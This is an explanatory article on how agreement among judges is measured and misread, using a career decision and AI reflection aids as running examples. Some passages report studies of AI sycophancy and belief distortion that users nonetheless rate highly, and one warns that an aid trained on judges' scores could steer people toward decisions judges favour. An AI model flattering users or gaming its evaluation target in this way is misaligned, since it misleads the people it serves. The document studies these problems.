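# Agreement Among Judges of Whether a Decision or Preference Is Good

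## Why people's decisions are rated by judges

Researchers who want to know whether someone has made a good decision often have no correct answer to compare it with, so they ask judges to score it. A judge is anyone who scores another's decision, preference or reasoning, and can be a doctor, a trained student, a member of the public or, increasingly, a language model. Agreement is how often judges give the same item the same score, or how close their scores are. Psychologists and doctors have measured it for decades. It now matters to AI developers too, because many of them treat judges' scores as the truth when they test or train a system.

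Suppose a woman of forty has a permanent post in a city planning office and an offer to join a friend's small firm. She spends an hour with a reflection aid, a tool (here an AI chatbot) that helps people think through their values or a decision. She goes over her savings, what she would miss and what she wants the next ten years to look like, and decides to leave. Three judges read the conversation and score her decision 2, 4 and 5 out of 5. The aid's builders want to know whether it helped her, but they have only those three scores and their average, 3.67.

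### Why not use the outcome, or ask her?

Medicine has a milder form of the same problem. For most conditions no single error-free test exists, so researchers who study a new diagnostic test often let a panel of experts decide which patients really have the disease. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 such studies. Of the 63 that gave a panel size, 29 used two members and 18 used three. Only 29 of the 81 reported how they handled disagreements. Still, a patient either has the disease or does not, and a better test might one day show which, while nobody expects such a test for the planner's decision.

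One way to rate a decision is to wait and see how it turns out. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) comes about as close as any study has to doing this properly. It used a website where people stuck on a decision could flip a virtual coin and were encouraged to follow the result. Of 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 concerned the question "Should I quit my job?" Because chance decided who got heads, comparing the heads and tails groups separates the effect of making a change from the character of the people who tend to make changes.

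For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, the estimated effect of a change on happiness depended on when Levitt asked. After two months it was 0.55 points, with a standard error of 0.50, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. After six months it was 2.15 points, with a standard error of 0.65. The number of completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six months, partly because the study ended before some people's second survey was due. The participants were mostly young, male, educated fans of Levitt's work, so the results may not apply to other people.

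Even a perfect follow-up with the planner could not separate the quality of her decision from luck, because she will only ever see the life she picked. If her friend's firm loses its main client in the spring, she may be miserable even though the decision was sound given everything she knew. If the firm thrives, that may be luck too. Levitt's estimates average out such luck over thousands of coin tosses by people who were close to undecided, but they don't show whether any one person chose well.

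People could instead rate their own decisions, since they know their own values better than any judge does. But when Levitt asked his participants at two months whether they had decided well, their answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with how happy they were at the time and 0.10 with how happy they were at six months (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Perhaps people are poor judges of their own decisions, or perhaps happiness is a poor measure of a decision. Either way, self-ratings and happiness cannot both be the standard for whether a decision was good.

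A further problem arises when researchers test an AI system, because the system may have shaped the satisfaction they then measure. Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to affirm what users already think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most participants who could choose between response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because its advice was better. Candour seems to lower satisfaction too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an AI with an objective persona had a mean satisfaction of 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.

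Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This is a correlation, and the researchers could seldom see whether any distortion took place. It is still a reason to doubt the planner's own rating, since she might well give top marks to an aid that talked her into the new job while making her feel understood.

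Checking whether people act on advice doesn't help much either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some talked with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked with it about hobbies. About 75% of the advice group later said they had followed the advice, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no better than the control group's. People can also approve of an adviser without changing their behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people thought AI advisers were more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but donated no differently whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody.

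People's ratings of their own thinking are not much more useful. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Before Action*, had 40 people write to a deliberately passive chatbot about a big decision, such as whether to work part-time or whether to have children. The participants rated the breadth and depth of their reflection close to 4 out of 5 on average, with little spread. But researchers who coded the texts saw large differences. Some people stayed within a single category of thought while others covered six, and about 80% elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts. If most people give themselves a 4 regardless of how they reflected, researchers can't use those ratings to distinguish a good reflection aid from a useless one.

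Judges avoid some of these problems. The aid has not spent an hour agreeing with them, and they can score the decision now, based on what the planner knew at the time. But unlike the planner, they will not have to live with the result, and they may not want what she wants.

### Experts, trained raters and lay panels

Three kinds of people usually do the scoring. Experts are one kind, and they bring knowledge of consequences and professional standards. For the planner, the expert might be a career counsellor who has watched many people leave public-sector jobs. Before their trial, Luettgau and colleagues had licensed professionals, including clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors, write the criteria and grade sample AI replies for harm.

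Trained raters need no special knowledge of careers. They are meant to apply a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score, consistently. The coders in the study by Tarvirdians and colleagues were three early-stage researchers. They learned a scheme of thought categories, tried it on six texts, discussed their differences, revised the scheme and then coded the other 40. They recorded which kinds of thought each person had expressed and whether the person had elaborated on them, but did not score the choice itself.

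Lay panels judge by the values of ordinary people, and the hope is that with enough members, individual quirks cancel out. Levitt used lay outsiders to separate his important questions from the less important ones. They rated the importance of each decision from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between any two raters was 0.707, which is high. But it is probably easier to judge how much quitting a job matters than whether a particular person was right to quit.

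Language models now also do a lot of scoring, often in place of one of these groups. In the UK trial, for example, a small model was trained on the professionals' grades and could then grade every message by itself.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

The scores 2, 4 and 5 show poor agreement about one decision. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rated, so estimating it would require the same three judges to score many decisions. It is high if the scores vary mostly between decisions and low if they vary mostly between judges. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. If the judges marked the planner's spelling, they could agree perfectly, and do so reliably over a hundred cases, but their scores would not measure anything about her decision.

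Studies in this literature often report kappa or the intraclass correlation (ICC). Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders' kappas of 0.69 and 0.79 in the reflection study count as substantial agreement. The ICC measures the reliability of numerical scores. An ICC of 0.27 for a single judge means that about 27% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the items. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

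Much of the appeal of both figures is that they are easy to compute without knowing any right answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that, partly for this reason, teams who label data for AI systems consistently use agreement as their main check on quality, although their concern is whether the labels are true. In a classroom example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), people who label students' engagement may agree closely with one another, yet an AI system trained on their labels will still miss the students who are engaged but quiet.

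The clearest case of judges agreeing and being wrong comes from research on faces. *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (Rule, Krendl and colleagues, 2013) showed students photographs of Nobel Peace Prize winners and of minor celebrities who had been arrested, and asked how trustworthy each man looked. One group saw the celebrities in ordinary media portraits. Any two students in that group agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.15, but the average rating of all 41 students had a reliability of 0.86, which is very good by most standards. Even so, the laureates and the celebrities scored almost the same, 3.96 and 4.02 out of 7. Another group saw the celebrities' arrest photographs instead and rated the laureates 4.23 and the celebrities 3.13, because the students were responding to the picture.

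Because an arrest may be a crude sign of untrustworthiness, Rule and colleagues later ran an experiment that tempted undergraduates to cheat on a test for a cash prize. Ratings of how trustworthy the students' faces looked were unrelated to who cheated, though ratings of how intelligent they looked correlated with their test scores. Some earlier studies had found a link between looking trustworthy and cooperating in economic games, so the evidence was then mixed. Jaeger and Oud later paid students for accurate predictions and again found no relation in two studies (*Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, 2022).

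Adding judges did not help with the faces, because the judges shared the same mistaken impression. Language models can also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the set. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

In the opposite case, which is closer to the planner's, judges disagree even though each applies a defensible standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. Although the psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was only 0.27 overall. It was 0.09 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers",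 which concerns how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI system.

On that quality, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Where a colleague had given a 4, this psychiatrist gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases, a pattern that carelessness does not produce. In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly told users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and pointed the user to professional help. Jafari and colleagues regard both positions as defensible within psychiatry, and note that the average of the two scores matches neither. Three psychiatrists are a small sample, and people can give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time, but the scores fit the explanation well. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that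 low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material rather than poor labeling.

### Scores as an evaluation target

An evaluation target is the score that an AI aid is tested against or trained to raise. The professionals' grades in the study by Luettgau and colleagues became one. The small model trained on them sorted replies into safe and harmful with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 70% when it had to name the exact level of harm on a five-step scale. Accuracy here means matching the professionals, so the model also learned any mistakes they made. During the trial, it caught harmful messages so that GPT-4o could write new ones.

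Developers who use people's ratings to train models do not always check how much the raters agree. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of the major papers on this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of the papers' methods sections gave no agreement figures.

If the builders of a reflection aid train it to raise the average score that judges give to people's decisions, the easiest way to succeed may be to steer people towards decisions the judges like. If the judges shared a distaste for leaving secure jobs, the aid would keep people in theirs, and the judges' close agreement would make the fault harder to notice. Tarvirdians and colleagues avoid this problem by declining to define good and bad choices; they want an assessment to show people the patterns in their own thinking rather than grade them. That is reasonable, but it leaves the builders unable to say whether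 people decide any better with the aid than without it.

Agreement among judges is not enough to decide when scores like the planner's 2, 4 and 5 can serve as an evaluation target, since the students agreed about the faces. Disagreement may not be enough either, if the judge who gave a 2 was asking whether she could cope with failing and the judge who gave a 5 was asking whether the new job suited what she cares about.

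## How agreement is calculated and misread

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, which is the number of items two judges score the same divided by the number they both scored. With three or more judges, researchers usually calculate it for every pair and take the average. Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two judges who each toss a coin to call decisions good or bad will agree on about half of them. Two judges who call nearly every decision good will agree on nearly all of them, even if neither has read them.

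### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It applies to two judges who sort items into categories, such as good and bad:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is percent agreement written as a proportion. Chance agreement is the proportion expected if each judge assigned categories at random, but used each category as often as they actually did. Kappa's denominator, 1 minus chance agreement, is the most by which observed agreement could exceed chance agreement, and kappa is the fraction of that amount the two judges achieved.

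Suppose two judges each call 90 of 100 decisions good and agree on 88 of the 100. Both call 84 good and 4 bad, and each calls 6 good that the other calls bad. If each judge instead picked 90 decisions at random to call good, the probability that both would call a given decision good is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that both would call it bad is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

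If each judge had instead called 50 decisions good and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would fall to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa would be 0.38 / 0.50, or 0.76. The judges agree equally often in both cases, but kappa more than doubles.

The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was sound enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the left eyes, which is also 88%, but both passed almost every eye and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the agreed cases split into 27 passes and 26 fails, kappa rose to 0.77. But lopsided scores don't always produce a low kappa. On the right eyes the vets again passed about nine in ten, but they disagreed about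 only one eye out of 58, and kappa was 0.91.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report a more extreme case in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had an AI model rewrite moral dilemmas posted on Reddit, then tested whether other models' verdicts changed. Two reviewers first checked 100 of the rewrites. When asked whether each rewrite had altered the feature it was supposed to alter, one reviewer said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the rewrites, but kappa was 0.00 because the agreement expected by chance was also 98%. A reviewer who always says yes will agree with the other reviewer whenever the other says yes, which here was 98% of the time. On another question, both reviewers said yes to all 100 rewrites, and kappa could not be calculated because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

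Elsewhere in the same study, two people read advice that AI models had written about the dilemmas and sorted it into five categories according to whom it blamed, if anyone. They agreed on only 67.8% of 59 answers, yet kappa was 0.588. A little arithmetic shows that chance agreement was only about 0.22, because they spread their answers over several categories. (They were classifying the models' verdicts rather than giving their own, so the figure does not show how far people agree about right and wrong.)

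### Is a low kappa a false alarm?

Statisticians call high percent agreement with a low kappa the "kappa paradox". At least one of the low kappas in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's review of the rewrites looks like a real failure to agree, although they attribute all of them to this paradox. The two reviewers also noted whether each rewrite contained unintended changes. One found such changes in 19 dilemmas and the other in 8, and they agreed on 75% of the set, which is possible only if they flagged exactly one dilemma in common. Chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, so the kappa of −0.04 describes the result better than the 75% does.

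The same goes for the two judges who each called 90 decisions good. Of the 16 decisions that at least one of them called bad, they agreed on only 4. If the builders of a reflection aid want judges who can spot a bad decision, 0.33 is more useful to them than 88%. Kowalska and colleagues recommend calculating agreement separately for each category. For "bad", it is twice the number of decisions both judges called bad, divided by the total number of "bad" ratings from the two judges, which gives 8 / 20, or 0.40. For "good", it is 168 / 180, or 0.93. The vets' agreement was 0.94 for passes and 0.22 for fails.

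However, kappa estimates chance agreement as if judges always guessed, which critics reasonably consider unrealistic. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains, two judges may call most cases good because they correctly recognise that most are good. Other coefficients estimate chance differently. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement for two categories at one half, which gives 0.76 for both sets of 100 decisions. Gwet's AC1 gives 0.76 for the balanced set and 0.85 for the lopsided one.

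A researcher could describe the same 88 agreements in the lopsided set as 0.33, 0.76 or 0.85. None of these figures shows whether the two judges recognised 84 good decisions or would call almost anything good, because the counts would be the same either way. It seems best for a paper to print all four counts (both good, both bad, and each kind of mismatch) so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

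Kappa also cannot reach 1 when two judges use the categories at different rates. One vet passed 58 left eyes and the other 53, so they had to disagree on at least five, and their kappa could not exceed 0.41. A low kappa may therefore partly reflect one judge being stricter, even if both would rank the cases in the same order.

### Ordered scores and larger panels

Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch as a complete disagreement. That makes sense for unordered categories, but it wastes information when the scores have an order. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, gives the example of a skill scale on which one judge says "advanced" and another "expert". They disagree, but much less than if one had said "none". Weighted kappa allows for this by giving each mismatch a penalty that grows with the distance between the scores:

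weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

In weighted kappa, the penalty for a disagreement can be the gap between two scores or the square of that gap. With the city planner's scores of 2, 4 and 5, the penalty for the gap between 4 and 5 is 1 either way, while the penalty for the gap between 2 and 5 is 3, or 9 if squared. Squaring therefore gives large disagreements much more weight relative to small ones. Because this choice affects the result, a paper that reports weighted kappa without naming the weights omits important information.

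Merging categories is a cruder way to allow for near misses. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced their five verdicts to two, according to whether the advice blamed the narrator, the coders' agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76. Most of the disagreements had been between neighbouring categories, such as blaming the narrator alone and blaming everybody. However, the merged scores no longer show whether the advice blamed anyone else.

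Weighted kappa is mainly for two judges. For three or more there is an unweighted extension called Fleiss' kappa, and a more flexible measure, Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

With numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between scores that different judges gave to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole data set, whichever items they belong to. With unordered categories, the researcher counts a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1 instead of squaring a difference. Alpha works with any number of judges and can include items that some judges skipped, as long as at least two scored them, which is useful in large studies where no judge reads every item.

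Lopsided scores can also make alpha low even when judges mostly agree. Alpha was −0.01 for the question on which the two reviewers of moral dilemmas agreed 98% of the time. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, this paradox affects all kappa-like measures, including those for several judges.

### The intraclass correlation

The ICC is for numerical scores from two or more judges. It starts from the idea that each score is the sum of several parts: the overall average, an amount for the item, an amount for the judge, and a remainder. The item's part is high if the decision is a good one in the eyes of judges generally, and the judge's part is high if the judge is generous. In the notation of ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, each part has its own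 variance (the usual measure of spread), and the ICC is the items' share of the total:

ICC for absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + judge variance + remaining variance)

ICC for consistency = item variance / (item variance + remaining variance)

The only difference is that the consistency version leaves out the judge variance, which reflects how much more lenient some judges are than others. (The remaining variance mixes judges' differing tastes with plain inconsistency, and separating those takes a different kind of study.)

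If a strict judge scores three decisions 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, the decisions' average scores are 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 1. The judges' average scores are 2 and 4, which have a variance of 2. No other variance remains, because the lenient judge's scores are always two points higher. (When some does remain, the researcher first has to subtract its contribution to the other two variances.) The ICC for absolute agreement is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33, and the ICC for consistency is 1. The table shows each measure for these six scores.

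| Measure | Kind of score | Number of judges | Result for the six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | Two, or an average over pairs | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two | −0.13 |
| Weighted kappa, squared penalties | Ordered categories | Two | 0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | Numerical (other versions suit categories or ranks) | Two or more, with gaps allowed | 0.00 |
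| ICC, absolute agreement, one judge | Numerical | Two or more | 0.33 |
| ICC, consistency, one judge | Numerical | Two or more | 1.00 |

Three decisions are far too few for a study, but the spread is not limited to this example. Ten Hove and colleagues note that agreement in a single data set can be labeled anywhere from poor to almost perfect, depending on the coefficient. They worry that researchers who want to defend a rating method could choose the coefficient that gives the highest agreement.

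The choice between consistency and absolute agreement should depend on how people will use the scores. Consistency is enough if the same judges score everyone in a trial of a reflection aid, because the strict judge lowers the marks of people with and without the aid by the same amount and the comparison is still fair. Absolute agreement is needed if each conversation goes to whichever judge is free, because the planner's mark then depends partly on who reads her conversation. It is also needed if the builders set a pass mark, such as 4 out of 5. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest reporting both, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure is a sign that some judges score systematically higher than others.

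Specialists disagree about whether the ICC is suitable for scores from 1 to 5. Gwet would treat numbers picked from a list fixed in advance as categories, while ten Hove and colleagues think researchers can estimate ICCs for such scores too. The choice matters less when two judges score many items, because weighted kappa with squared penalties is then very close to the ICC for absolute agreement.

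### One judge or the average of several

Each ICC also has two forms, one for the reliability of a single judge's scores and one for the reliability of a panel's average score. The second is higher because judges' individual quirks partly cancel out in the average. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the increase.

Let T be the variance that comes from real differences between items, and E the variance that comes from everything else when one judge does the scoring. The reliability of one judge is r = T / (T + E). Now average the scores of k judges whose errors are independent. The differences between items stay the same, but the error variance shrinks to E / k:

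reliability of the average = T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E turns T into r and E into 1 − r. The result is kr / (kr + 1 − r), which is the same as:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When three psychiatrists rated AI replies to mental health messages, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.27. For the average of all three, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.27 / (1 + 2 × 0.27) = 0.53. The ICC nearly doubles even though the psychiatrists' agreement with each other hasn't changed.

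Published figures follow the formula closely. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three people rated AI answers to questions that patients ask after back surgery. For accuracy, the study reports an ICC of 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the average of three. The figures were 0.154 and 0.353 for relevance, and 0.524 and 0.768 for overall quality. The study treats its comparisons between models on relevance, clarity and patient safety as provisional because even the average ratings were unreliable on those measures.

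Many papers report only the ICC for the average of the judges' ratings, sometimes without saying so, and it can be much higher than the ICC for a single judge. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers assessed medical guidelines. The ICC was 0.73 for one reviewer, labeled "substantial", and 0.91 for the average of the four, labeled "almost perfect". In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items, and the ICC was 0.31 for one person and 0.99 for the average. With a panel that large, the ICC for the average will be near 1 for almost any judges who agree slightly more than chance.

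Readers who know the number of judges can convert the reliability of their average score into the reliability of a single judge. If the average of k judges has reliability R, a single judge has reliability R / (k − (k − 1)R). *A Reliable Method to Assess Keel Bone Fractures in Laying Hens* reports 0.985 for the average of 14 observers who scored X-rays. This gives about 0.82 for one observer, which is lower but still good.

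The averaged figure is the right one when people will use the average. *Better Together*, a study of raters who score intelligence reports, and Koo and Li's (2016) *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* both base the choice on how the scores will be used. If three judges will read every conversation with the reflection aid, 0.53 describes the scores the builders will have. If three judges take part in a pilot but only one reads each conversation after that, the right figure is 0.27. The builders can also use the formula to find how many judges a study needs, though the answer depends on what the judges cost and how else the builders could improve their scores.

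The assumption that errors are independent may not hold. The calculation counts any prejudice shared by all the judges as part of T, which is how the students' average rating of trustworthiness from faces could be so reliable and still wrong.

### A narrow range of items

Because the ICC is a share of the total variation, it depends on the items as well as the judges. Suppose judges score a wide mix of decisions, from reckless to excellent, and the item variance is 1.5. Leniency and all other differences between judges add a variance of 0.5, so the ICC is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. If the same judges score only sensible decisions, with an item variance of 0.25, and differ as much as before, the ICC drops to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. The typical gap between two judges is still about one point, but the decisions are now so alike that a gap of that size can change their order.

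When the items vary little, numerical scores have much the same problem that lopsided categories cause for kappa. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Koo and Li warn that a low ICC may reflect a lack of variety among the items, or too few items or judges, rather than poor agreement. They advise using at least 30 varied items and three judges where possible.

A test of a reflection aid will probably include few absurd decisions, because people who have spent an hour thinking about whether to change jobs seldom make them. Most of the decisions may deserve a 3 or a 4. A low ICC would then be evidence that the judges can't rank these decisions, but not that they are careless or that their standards differ more than other people's. If the test set includes some obviously terrible decisions, the judges will get a high ICC, and the aid's builders may wrongly expect them to distinguish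 one sensible choice from another.

Gwet discusses Finn's coefficient as an alternative to the ICC for items that are very similar. It compares the judges' disagreement with the disagreement that random scoring would produce, and ignores the spread of the items. On a scale from 1 to 5, random scores have a variance of 2, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 / 2, or 0.75, for both sets of decisions. However, it would be a perfect 1 even if every judge gave every decision a 4. It may be more useful to report the ICC together with the spread of the items and the typical gap between judges in points, so that readers can see whether a low ICC comes from similar items or from disagreement between judges.

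### Labels and cut-offs

Most papers translate their coefficient into a word, and three sets of words are especially common. The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed one for kappa in 1977, and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti another for clinical assessments. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for the study of texts and media, gave stricter advice about when to trust data. The table applies all three to the single-psychiatrist figure of 0.27, the three-psychiatrist figure of 0.53 and the kappa of 0.76 from the balanced example.

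| Scale | Bands | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Below 0 poor; 0 to 0.20 slight; 0.21 to 0.40 fair; 0.41 to 0.60 moderate; 0.61 to 0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect | Fair | Moderate | Substantial |
| Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40 to 0.59 fair; 0.60 to 0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
| Krippendorff | Below 0.667 too low to rely on; 0.667 to 0.80 tentative conclusions only; 0.80 and above reliable | Too low | Too low | Tentative |

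A coefficient of 0.76 is thus "excellent" on one scale and only good enough for tentative conclusions on another. On a fourth scale, from Koo and Li, it is "good", and the threshold for "excellent" is 0.90. The scales were meant for different coefficients, but researchers often apply one scale's labels to a coefficient it wasn't meant for. For example, the appraisal of medical guidelines described its ICCs as "substantial" and "almost perfect".

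The main objection to all these scales is that their cut-offs, such as 0.60 and 0.75, are conventions. Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary, Kowalska and colleagues say much the same of such scales in general, and Koo and Li acknowledge that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability, though they propose their own bands. The labels also hide what affects the number, including how lopsided the scores were, how varied the items were and how many judges' scores were averaged.

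It helps to fix a cut-off before collecting data, so that researchers can't decide afterwards that whatever they got was acceptable. The cut-off should depend on how the score will be used. Liljequist and colleagues make this point about the ICC, and it seems right for the other coefficients too. A score too noisy to tell the planner whether she chose well might still show, when averaged over a thousand people, that one version of an aid leads to better-rated decisions than another.

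### Confidence intervals

Every coefficient is an estimate from a limited set of items and would have differed with another set. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the two judges who each called 90 of 100 decisions good, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.04 to 0.62 around the kappa of 0.33. On Landis and Koch's scale, that interval runs from slight to substantial agreement. For the balanced scores, the interval is narrower, about 0.63 to 0.89, even though the numbers of decisions and agreements are the same.

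Kappa is so imprecise with lopsided scores because it then depends on a handful of items. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's paper, one reviewer said yes 99 times out of 100 and the other 95 times on each of two questions about the rewritten dilemmas. Kappa was 0.32 on the first question and −0.02 on the second, only because the reviewers agreed on a no for one dilemma on the first and for none on the second.

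Koo and Li therefore recommend basing the verbal label on the confidence interval rather than the estimate. In the study of answers about back surgery, the averaged ICC for overall quality was 0.768, which is good on their scale, but the interval was 0.64 to 0.85, so "moderate to good" is more accurate. For relevance, the averaged ICC was 0.353 with an interval of 0.08 to 0.55, so agreement could be anywhere from close to useless to just about moderate.

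Confidence intervals for kappa can also mislead. In small samples, the usual formula can give limits outside the possible range. For the dogs' right eyes, it gave an interval from 0.66 to 1.17, although kappa cannot exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Kowalska and colleagues point out that two eyes from the same dog tend to be alike, so counting them as separate cases makes the interval too narrow. Counting several decisions by the same person as separate cases would cause the same problem.

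A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the coefficient each time. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* did this 5,000 times with 132 chatbot answers to dental questions, keeping the three evaluators' scores for each answer together. Because the procedure redrew the answers but not the evaluators, its intervals show only how much the result might change with other answers. With a panel of three, the uncertainty from the choice of evaluators could easily be larger.

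## Choosing what judges rate and by whose standard

The three judges who gave the city planner's decision a 2, a 4 and a 5 may all have been right. A judge asked to rate the decision could rate its outcome, the option the planner chose, the reasoning that led her to it, or the preference that drove it. If the builders of the reflection aid don't say which they mean, each judge has to pick one.

Suppose the planner's savings would cover eight months without pay, her friend's firm has work booked for a year, and people with her experience can usually find another planning job. Leaving is then a reasonable option, however she arrived at it. But in the conversation she accepted her friend's sales forecast without asking to see the accounts, and she never considered what she would do if the firm closed. She most wants to see her designs built, and her office has not given her that chance for years.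 Suppose also that the firm loses its main client in the spring and she is out of work by the summer.

| What the judge rates | What the judge asks | Possible score | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How did things turn out? | 1 | She lost the new job within a year |
| Option | Was leaving a good choice, given what she could have known? | 4 | She had savings, and a way back into planning |
| Reasoning | Did she examine the facts and alternatives well? | 2 | She never checked the firm's accounts |
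| Preference | Is what she wants worth acting on? | 5 | She wants to see her work built |

The average of 2, 4 and 5 doesn't describe the option, the reasoning or the preference. It could also hide the aid's effect. If the aid had persuaded her to look at the accounts and she had still left, her reasoning would have improved but the option would have been the same. Reasoning seems the natural thing to rate when a tool is meant to help people think, and researchers have rated forecasters' reasoning separately from their forecasts. But careful reasoning from false information can still lead to a bad option, so the builders may want a score for each.

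### Outcome bias

The outcome needs special care because it affects how judges score everything else. In the first of five experiments in Baron and Hershey's (1988) *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Over seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

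Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes sensible. If judges don't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that the decision-maker ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by giving the students all the relevant information. In their third experiment, 40 people rated gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, so there was nothing more to know. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing the gamble scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

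In the fifth experiment, each of 111 students read about another student who drew cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. The other student chose either an ordinary deck or one with an unknown mix of colours for the first draw, then switched decks for the second. When the student started with the unknown deck and won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose again and 1 became less willing. When the student started with the unknown deck and lost both draws, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had made the better decision, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and drawing a red one is a reason to stay.

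People showed the bias even when they knew that outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment about this, and seven said they should ignore the outcome. Those seven still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four showed the bias.

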